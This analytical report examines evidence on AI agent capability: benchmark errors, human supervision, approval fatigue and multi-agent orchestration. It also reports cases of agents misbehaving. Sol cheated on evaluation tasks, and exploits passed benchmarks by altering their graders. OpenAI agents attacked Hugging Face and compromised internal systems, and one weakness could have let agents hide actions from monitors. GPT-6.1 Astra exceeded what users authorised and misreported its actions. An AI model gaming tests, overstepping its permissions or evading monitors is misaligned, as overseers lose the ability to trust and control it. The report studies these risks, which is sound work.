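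Counting runs with cheating as failures can make a forecast of ability too pessimistic, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes makes the forecast too optimistic, because the same exploits won't work on ordinary jobs. Excluding these runs avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. Undetected cheating would raise the estimate under all three methods.

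METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a shop. A refund agent that marks an order as refunded without paying the customer has failed. Someone assessing whether an AI could do dangerous work also needs the higher estimates, which count cheating as success, because a model that can hack a test may have other abilities that the strict score doesn't reflect.

Future models may cheat even more effectively if the test makes it possible. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests in a part of the system the agent could alter, then accepted the results. A harness should run the grader somewhere the agent can't reach.

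Even when an agent passes tasks legitimately, its pass rate can miss behaviour that matters to a shop. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same chance of solving a task in all five runs. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but they cover a risk that the pass rate did not reveal.

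An evaluator may also depend on the company whose model it tests. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How the errors combine in a forecast

Suppose a fifth of the tasks in a refund benchmark reject every correct answer, and the agent can look up the answers to another tenth. If B and L are these two shares and p is the agent's true success rate, then:

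> Reported score = L + (1 − B − L) × p = 0.1 + 0.7 × p

| True success rate | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |

The benchmark makes the weakest agent look slightly better than it is and the strongest one much worse. When the true rate rises by 70 points, the measured rate rises by only 49. No agent can score above 80%, so a forecast that agents will reach 99% on this benchmark could never come true.

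Suppose an older agent also had a true success rate of 60% but could not find the leaked answers. It would score 48% (0.8 × 60%). The newer agent's 52% would look like an improvement, even though the two agents differ only in their access to the answers. In a real benchmark, B and L are uncertain and can differ between agents, so a forecaster can't simply reverse the formula to recover the true rate. The formula is more useful for checking how much a conclusion changes across plausible values of B and L.

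### Should everyone use the same tests?

The case for standard tests is that they make results comparable and let people share the work of finding faults. When CAIS repaired Harbor, every other user could benefit. Princeton found its leaks by auditing the scaffold, and it discovered from logs that a τ-bench scaffold included examples from the benchmark. Without shared code and records, each supplier could repeat the same mistakes and outsiders might never know.

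However, a fixed test becomes less informative over time as developers train models to do well on it, copies of the answers spread, and scores reach the maximum. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and some of that rise may have come from training for the test or exposure to the answers. A shared harness can also introduce the same error into every result. For example, if its grader rejects a valid refund, all the agents it tests will look worse.

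These arguments are less opposed than they seem, because testers can replace the tasks in a standard harness while keeping the budget, logs and scoring rules the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of a task by renaming data fields, reordering results or making tools fail. An agent can't simply look up the answer to a version that didn't exist before the test.

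For the refund agent, a generator could vary the product, the price and the number of days since delivery. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the generator can calculate the right outcome from the same numbers it used to create the request. But it will only produce the kinds of situations its author thought of. An agent could learn to handle those and still mishandle a request from a customer whose parcel went to a neighbour.

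More varied tasks need more flexible graders, which are hard to generate. Zhang and colleagues built a system called Veritas that writes a grader for a task without seeing any solution. They compared the graders' verdicts with official ones that had passed their checks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, ahead of seven general-purpose coding agents. It scored only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on a related science benchmark, neither of which the team had used to design it.

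Most of the generated graders' wrong verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. Replacing old tasks with automatically graded ones could therefore close leaks but cause more correct solutions to be rejected, the same fault that held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. All the graders in this comparison came from one model, GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might produce better ones. For now, people need to check a sample of the verdicts.

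OpenAI prefers tasks that experts write privately. This reduces leaks and lets the experts choose realistic problems, but it costs more, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks for faults. An independent auditor with access to the tasks could partly solve the inspection problem. Publishing each set after retiring it would let everyone else check the old results.

New tasks also make progress harder to measure, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones. A shop can check this by testing last year's agent on both sets under the same conditions. If that agent scores 94% on the old set and 89% on the new one, the new set is probably harder. A new agent that scores 93% on the new set is then likely to be an improvement, even though the old agent scored 94% on the old set.

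## Finding out how much supervision working agents need

A benchmark usually tests an agent alone, but a person often supervises an agent at work. In the shop, an employee might approve each refund before the agent issues it, check the day's refunds in the evening, or watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. People call all three keeping a "human in the loop", but they take very different amounts of time and catch different mistakes. An employee who checks in the evening, for example, finds a wrong refund only after the agent has issued it.

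When a survey reports that companies supervise their agents, or have stopped, readers need to know what employees working with the agents do. They also need to know who answered, what the respondents counted as an agent, and whether the agent was in regular use or still in a pilot.

### What developers reported in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned people who build agents rather than executives who buy them. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, of which 14 were in regular use and six were pilots. The main results cover only the 86 survey responses that described agents with real users.

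The study's best-known numbers come from even smaller groups, because every survey question was optional. The last column shows how much each result could vary by chance alone.

| Finding | Share | Based on | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers | 56% to 79% |
| The team uses an existing model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviews | 48% to 85% |
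| People evaluate the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers | 57% to 86% |

Pan and colleagues' abstract describes the 74% as teams that depend "primarily" on human evaluation. But respondents could tick several methods, and 52% also ticked a language model as judge and 42% fixed rules, so the answers don't show which method teams relied on most. The interviews give slightly more support for "primarily", since every team that used a model as judge also had people review its verdicts.

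The sample over-represents the researchers' own contacts and people who attended agent events in Berkeley. Because the sample includes only agents that had reached users, the study can show how working agents were built, but not what share of agent projects succeed.

### Why the teams chose fixed workflows

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the developers had set the order of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for doctors, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order. Much of this system is a workflow under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

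The teams gave up some capability to get more predictable behaviour. With a fixed sequence of steps, an expert knows exactly where to check the work, and the sequence often matches a process the business already had. Teams limited the number of steps because the tasks were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs caused delays.

The teams also had few ways to find out whether an agent could safely be given more freedom. Programmers can run tests, but the team behind an insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring of live use.

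Many teams limited the damage an agent could do instead of trying to prevent every error. One agent that investigates computer faults can read live systems and write a report, but an engineer makes any changes. About half of the agents in the survey served their companies' own employees, who can spot and report mistakes more easily than customers can. An agent described as "in production" may therefore have daily users but be unable to change anything important.

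### How well the 2025 results have held up

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. METR has since measured time horizons several times longer in newer models, so today's agents could probably work for longer before they need help. The 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* repeats the 2025 percentages, so these figures are still from 2025 even when the citation is dated 2026.

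The agents people use may have changed less than the models. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A user's message led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than 100. The average is close to the ten-step limit in Pan and colleagues' survey, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because a user may write again simply to assign the next task.

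The reasons for fixed workflows should also still apply to models released after 2025, because a better model doesn't make insurance errors come to light sooner or supply the missing test tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that human oversight may remain a deliberate part of the design. This is more convincing for medicine and insurance than for programming, where automatic tests already check some of the work.

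### Why company surveys range from 10% to 60%

Surveys published since August 2026 differ widely on how many companies let agents act alone. The highest figure is in *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), a press release from Caylent, which sells cloud and AI services. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed business and government leaders. News reports cover three other surveys: the research firm Vanson Bourne's, in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026); Deloitte's, in News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026); and one by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

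| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caylent | 200 leaders of large North American companies | Agents already run autonomously in live use | 59.5% |
| Vanson Bourne (Help Net Security) | 3,600 managers at large companies | AI can act without routine review or approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |
| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents make or approve important business decisions | 41% |
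| Deloitte (News Anyway) | 501 US business leaders | Many agents work together at scale | 15% |
| TCS (Sostav) | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries | Agents decide in several business functions without human approval | 10% |

All five figures could be accurate. A shop whose only agent issues refunds unattended could answer yes to Caylent's question. It would have to answer no to TCS's question, because refunds are just one function, and to Deloitte's, because it has just one agent. Vanson Bourne's respondents were also answering about chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a set routine). Such software often ran without human approval long before language models, so counting it exaggerates how much freedom companies have recently given agents.

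Adoption figures don't measure how closely people supervise agents. McKinsey found that the share of large companies scaling up agents rose, but the share reporting an effect on profit didn't rise with it, so wider use is not yet evidence that agents work well enough to pay off. In Deloitte's survey, 42% of companies were still testing small numbers of agents, and 70% of leaders named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier.

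Here too, intentions are poor evidence of results. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026) reports that Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 leaders in late 2025. A quarter had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into regular use, and more than half expected to do so within months. The 2026 survey asked different people a different question, so it can't show how many of those leaders met that expectation.

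In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year, but EY didn't ask how serious the problems were, and it included errors that someone blocked in time. A shop would count if an employee stopped an agent from issuing one wrong refund. The survey's figures on control are more useful. Only 52% of organisations monitor most or all of their agents live, and 65% say they can halt an agent immediately.

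### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Usage records show what people do rather than what managers believe. In Anthropic's 2026 study of autonomy in Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users, The Decoder reports.

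These results are consistent because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it partway. Experienced users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action, so a falling approval rate doesn't mean they have stopped supervising.

It doesn't prove they trust the agent more, either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may just have changed a setting they disliked. The comparison may also exaggerate how much any one person changes. Users who had a bad experience may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group.

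*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a post on a professional forum, reports another result from the study. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth rather than jumping with each new model, and Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than people gave them. That is plausible, but the rise could also be smooth because users switched to new models gradually.

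People can also supervise an agent before it starts, by giving it better instructions. In the 400,000 sessions Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions for each message from an expert in the subject, compared with five for a novice, yet experts' sessions succeeded more often. A language model judged both expertise and success from the records, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a shop that wants to spend less time approving refunds may gain more from a clear refund policy than from a new model.

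### People approve commands they should refuse

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing step-by-step approval in Claude Code with an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The change applied to most individual and small-team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

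Anthropic therefore tested how well people spot a bad request. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

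The testers would also have added little as a second check. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Their 13.6% may therefore be too low for people at work. These facts don't explain the fall over a session as easily, and such a fall matters for an employee who approves several hundred refunds a day. People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions, though a user might reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

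Anthropic extended the automated check to most of its Claude apps in late October, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Approval rates from before and after the August change aren't comparable, because many users will have stopped approving actions even though they made no decision about trust.

### Agents still need help with long research tasks

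AI companies give their own agents unusually long tasks, so their records show where agents still need supervision. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks. If humans intervened in the same share of those successes, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without help.

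A researcher might interrupt an agent because an earlier result has changed the plan, rather than because the agent needs help. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Even so, a forecaster who takes "35% success" as the success rate of an unsupervised agent would overestimate that rate by at least a factor of two.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No measured area has reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among the index's weaknesses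 that Anthropic used AI to help rate the work and that there is no standard method.

People can't watch this much work step by step. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, so someone who only watched would still have to follow three agents at once. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

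The blocking rate could be low because the agents rarely try anything dangerous or because the monitor misses a lot. Nobody can tell which without testing the monitor, for instance with planted commands like those in the Claude Code study.

### Supervision also became tighter in 2026

In July, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to more of its agents' work, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for that work. Staff are now expected to stop an agent if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

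On 20 September, a research agent that was supposed to work offline got limited internet access. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff missed it by a wide margin.

OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, and OpenAI said there might be more, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI counted as 11 days after the pause began (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). By then, the company had barred internet access and repaired weaknesses that its own test agents had found.

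Later in October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Counts of blocked or flagged actions leave out any that are hidden from the monitoring system.

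OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less help. In tests, it sometimes did more than the user had authorised without asking first, and it did not always report its actions accurately (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But it was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Such persistence can raise an agent's success rate and also make it more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

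A refund agent with three approved tools can't do what these research agents did, but it could still misreport a refund.

### Reliability, habit or cost?

Measured reliability explains little of the move towards less supervision. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set that could have justified supervising less. Claude Code users had their own experience, which is some evidence of reliability but too little to rule out rare disasters. A programmer who has seen no disasters in 750 sessions can be 95% confident only that they happen in fewer than about one in 250 sessions.

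Habit and cost explain more. People stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless, and companies run more agents than their staff can follow. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Human checking doesn't get cheaper when tokens do, so a company may cut back on it even if its agents haven't become more accurate.

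Some companies may have the better reason that they can catch and undo mistakes. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. This 6% were also more likely to have stopped every incorrect action before it took effect (77% compared with 62%). EY warns that this is only a correlation, and companies with good controls may also have chosen safer tasks.

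The shop can find out how much its own supervision achieves. Say the agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 30 are wrong:

| Share of errors the employee catches | Wrong refunds paid with approval | Wrong refunds paid without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 26 | 30 |
| 90% | 3 | 30 |

In the first case, the shop could drop the approval step and notice almost no difference. The manager might conclude that the agent had become reliable, when the employee had been approving nearly everything. In the second case, dropping the step would lead to ten times as many wrong payments from the same agent.

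To learn which case applies, the shop can put some wrong refunds in the employee's queue, with payment blocked, and count how many the employee refuses. It can then let the agent issue a random sample of small refunds without approval and have someone audit every one. A forecaster would need to know how often the people watching agents catch a mistake, and how often agents finish a task correctly with no intervention, at many companies. The surveys published so far don't report either figure.

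## Testing whether narrow agents can be combined into a larger system

An employee who checks a refund before the agent issues it can catch a mistake. In a system made of agents, the next agent usually acts on the result without a person checking it. Sorting out the orders left by the bankrupt supplier might take a chain of 20 steps by different agents. If each step is right 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

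### What a check adds and what shared errors take away

Now add a check after every step that catches 90% of errors and lets the agent try once more. A step comes out right if the first attempt is right, or if the check catches a wrong first attempt and the second attempt is right:

> 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.993

A chain of 20 such steps succeeds 86% of the time. Without a check, the agents would have to cut their error rate from 5% to 0.7% to do as well.

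This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a second attempt has the same 95% chance as the first. It also assumes that the check never rejects a correct result, that the job can be divided into separate parts, and that nothing is lost when one agent hands its work to the next.

The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent. Agents built on the same model, including one that checks the others' work, may all misread the same clause in the supplier's contract. The table shows what happens if 60% of retries repeat the original mistake, or if the check catches only 13% of errors.

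| | Each step | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| Check catches 90%, retries are independent | 99.3% | 86% |
| Check catches 90%, 60% of retries repeat the mistake | 96.8% | 52% |
| Check catches 13%, retries are independent | 95.6% | 41% |
| Check catches 13%, 60% of retries repeat the mistake | 95.3% | 38% |

In the bottom row, the shop pays for 20 checks and gains two percentage points.

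False alarms do less harm than missed errors. If a check that catches 90% of errors also rejects 10% of correct results, the job still succeeds 79% of the time, but the agents have to redo 14% of the steps, up from 4.5% without false alarms.

Multiplying success rates can also underestimate a chain's reliability. If each of 20 agents fails on the same 5% of jobs and succeeds on the rest, the chain completes 95% of jobs, but multiplying their success rates gives only 36%. The shop therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each agent.

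### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of tiny agents that made more than a million moves in a row without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

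Meyerson and colleagues used a new agent for every move, each a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The agent received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. No agent received the rest of the history, so the input didn't grow as the moves accumulated.

The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If one response is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong responses agree with each other, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with this probability:

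> p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The whole puzzle succeeds with that probability raised to the power of the number of moves. For short responses, the error rate was around one in a thousand, which gives:

| Required lead | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

On the same assumptions, a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves, so the cost per move rises very slowly as the job gets longer.

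The method needs very small steps. If each agent made 1,000 moves instead of one, two agents would rarely agree on the whole sequence. With a 1% error rate per move, the cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold.

Voting also needs errors that differ from one attempt to the next. If the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one at one step in 100,000, a million-step job contains about ten steps that voting will probably get wrong, however many votes the system collects. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random positions, and it got no position wrong both times.

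On the full puzzle, though, the first two responses were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, especially when the responses were long or badly formatted. The system therefore discarded any response that broke the format or ran past 750 tokens, rather than repairing it. Long responses were a sign of confusion and were only around 90% accurate. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds.

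The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers put the strategy in every prompt, and the position of the disks contains everything else the next agent needs. The strategy allows only one right move at each step, so a program can compare votes exactly. The researchers also knew all the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. In the bankruptcy, by contrast, nobody knows at the start what the steps are, and two good letters to the same customer may not share any sentences.

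Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the agents solved a problem no single agent could solve. Tomašev and colleagues proposed a similar result as a sign of a patchwork AGI, but they asked for it across a wide range of fields. In this experiment the agents solved one puzzle, which people had divided into steps. A single agent that could write and run code would have solved it easily. The experiment is strong evidence that checking can make a long chain of steps reliable once somebody has defined them. It doesn't show that agents can define the steps themselves, which Meyerson and colleagues treat as a separate, open question.

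### Teams help with divisible jobs and hurt with sequential ones

Dividing a job among agents and putting their results together is called orchestration. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
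- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a managing agent, but its members can also talk to each other.

Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested these designs with nine models on six benchmarks, keeping the tools and instructions the same. The teams' percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

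| Benchmark tasks | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the change was −0.3%.

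The records of the runs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, a team could assign news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. A single agent worked through these topics in turn and covered each one thinly. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three steps: it looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages about these steps.

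In the bankruptcy, separate agents can look up the 400 orders because no order depends on another. Deciding whom to refund first is harder to divide among them, because cash is limited and every refund leaves less for the next customer.

Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistics are weaker than that. The result that survives their strictest tests is that teams also tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. The term that produces the 45% threshold narrowly misses the usual statistical standard in one test and fails the other. The threshold also can't explain why centralised teams did so much better on financial analysis and so much worse on command-line tasks, since single agents succeeded about 35% of the time on both, and whether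 a task can be divided among agents seems to matter more.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks, which they found was only about 10% to 30%.

Their efficiency figures are harder to interpret. Every design supposedly had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, and single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate. Yet centralised teams reportedly had less than a third as many successes per token. These claims can all be true only if the budget left out some tokens, such as those in messages between agents.

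The models were also no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The large gain on financial tasks and the large loss in Minecraft are much more reliable findings than the small differences in between.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. They then applied the list to 1,642 records of runs, mostly with older models. The types form three groups, illustrated here with the bankruptcy:

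- Specification and design account for 44.2% of failures. For example, nobody told the refund agent what to do about part-paid orders.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. The delivery agent might know that a parcel has left the warehouse but not tell the refund agent.
- Verification accounts for 23.5%. A checking agent might confirm that every refund has an amount without confirming that the amount is right.

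Better communication between agents could therefore prevent at most a third of these failures. A shared protocol such as Agent2Agent would prevent even fewer, because it carries only the messages that agents send.

Communication can also cause failures, because agents that see each other's answers stop being independent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a task over several rounds. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Agents agreed too early or dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer. But the failures suggest collecting votes before any discussion, as Meyerson and colleagues did by never letting their agents see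 each other's votes.

### A team may win only because it spends more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports one of the largest gains from combining agents. A lead agent built on Claude Opus 4 planned the research and handed parts of it to agents built on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed.

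The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic says its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve a problem.

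A single agent with four times the budget might therefore have closed much of the gap, but Anthropic does not report that comparison. The team's members can, however, read different sources at the same time, which a single agent can't do even with a larger budget. This saves time, and no agent has to keep everything in one long text.

Anthropic's engineers also had to teach the lead agent to delegate. Early versions started 50 agents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without further detail, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers fixed much of this by writing rules into the prompts, so people were still deciding how to organise the work. In 2025, the engineers also considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because its parts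 depend on each other.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela made the missing comparison on a different kind of task, questions that require combining several facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens. With models from three families, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless something seriously impaired its use of the text it was given. This suggests that many reported gains from using several agents come from extra computing. But answering these questions is a much smaller task than compiling a list of several hundred board members, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that are too much for a single agent.

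Adding more agents soon stops being worthwhile. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, doubling the size of a team nearly tripled the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, still rose with every agent added.

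### Orchestration made the strongest current models worse

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,514 tasks that required finding and combining data from files, databases and the web. In the orchestrated version, the same model filled every role, including a planner that divided each task among specialist agents and a verifier that accepted each result or sent it back.

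| What the single agent tends to do | Models | Change in accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

These averages imply that orchestration roughly doubled the cost of a correct answer in all three groups. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, a business might still save money if a person checks every answer and the checks cost much more than the tokens. Accuracy also doubled for these two models, so the business would need half as many checks per correct answer.

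Extra calls don't explain most of the team's advantage over a single GPT-5.5 agent. When Sourati and colleagues made the single agent use as many calls as the team, or forced it to examine the data first, it closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent would take one action and then repeat its earlier answer. The planner helped because it kept requesting evidence, so the team benefited from its structure as well as from any extra calls.

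But the structure mostly corrected a recurring mistake that stronger models no longer make. Orchestrated GPT-5.5 got about 58% of tasks right, while the three strongest models got between 61% and 70% right on their own. Low initial accuracy alone didn't predict a large benefit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both started between 21% and 25%, but orchestration raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one.

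The verifier was a poor check, approving 87% of the wrong answers that the three strongest models gave. It may have caught more than 13% of all errors, because errors that it caught and an agent then fixed don't appear among these wrong answers. Still, a 90% catch rate looks very optimistic for a checker built on the same model as the agents it checks.

The verifier could also be too strict. One question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly on its own in four calls. In the orchestrated version, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as data on fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that nobody could determine the answer.

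Sourati and colleagues tested only one orchestration design, and another might do better. Their tasks were also small enough for a strong model to handle alone, so the study doesn't rule out gains on much larger jobs. It still gives forecasters reason to doubt that teams of agents will keep their advantage as models improve, because a team that now does a job better than a single model may only add cost if the next model can do that job alone.

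### Are small specialised models enough for most steps?

In the experiments by Meyerson, Kim, Sourati and their colleagues, the "specialists" were general models given different instructions. But people who forecast that narrow agents will be combined into a larger system usually imagine agents that were built separately.

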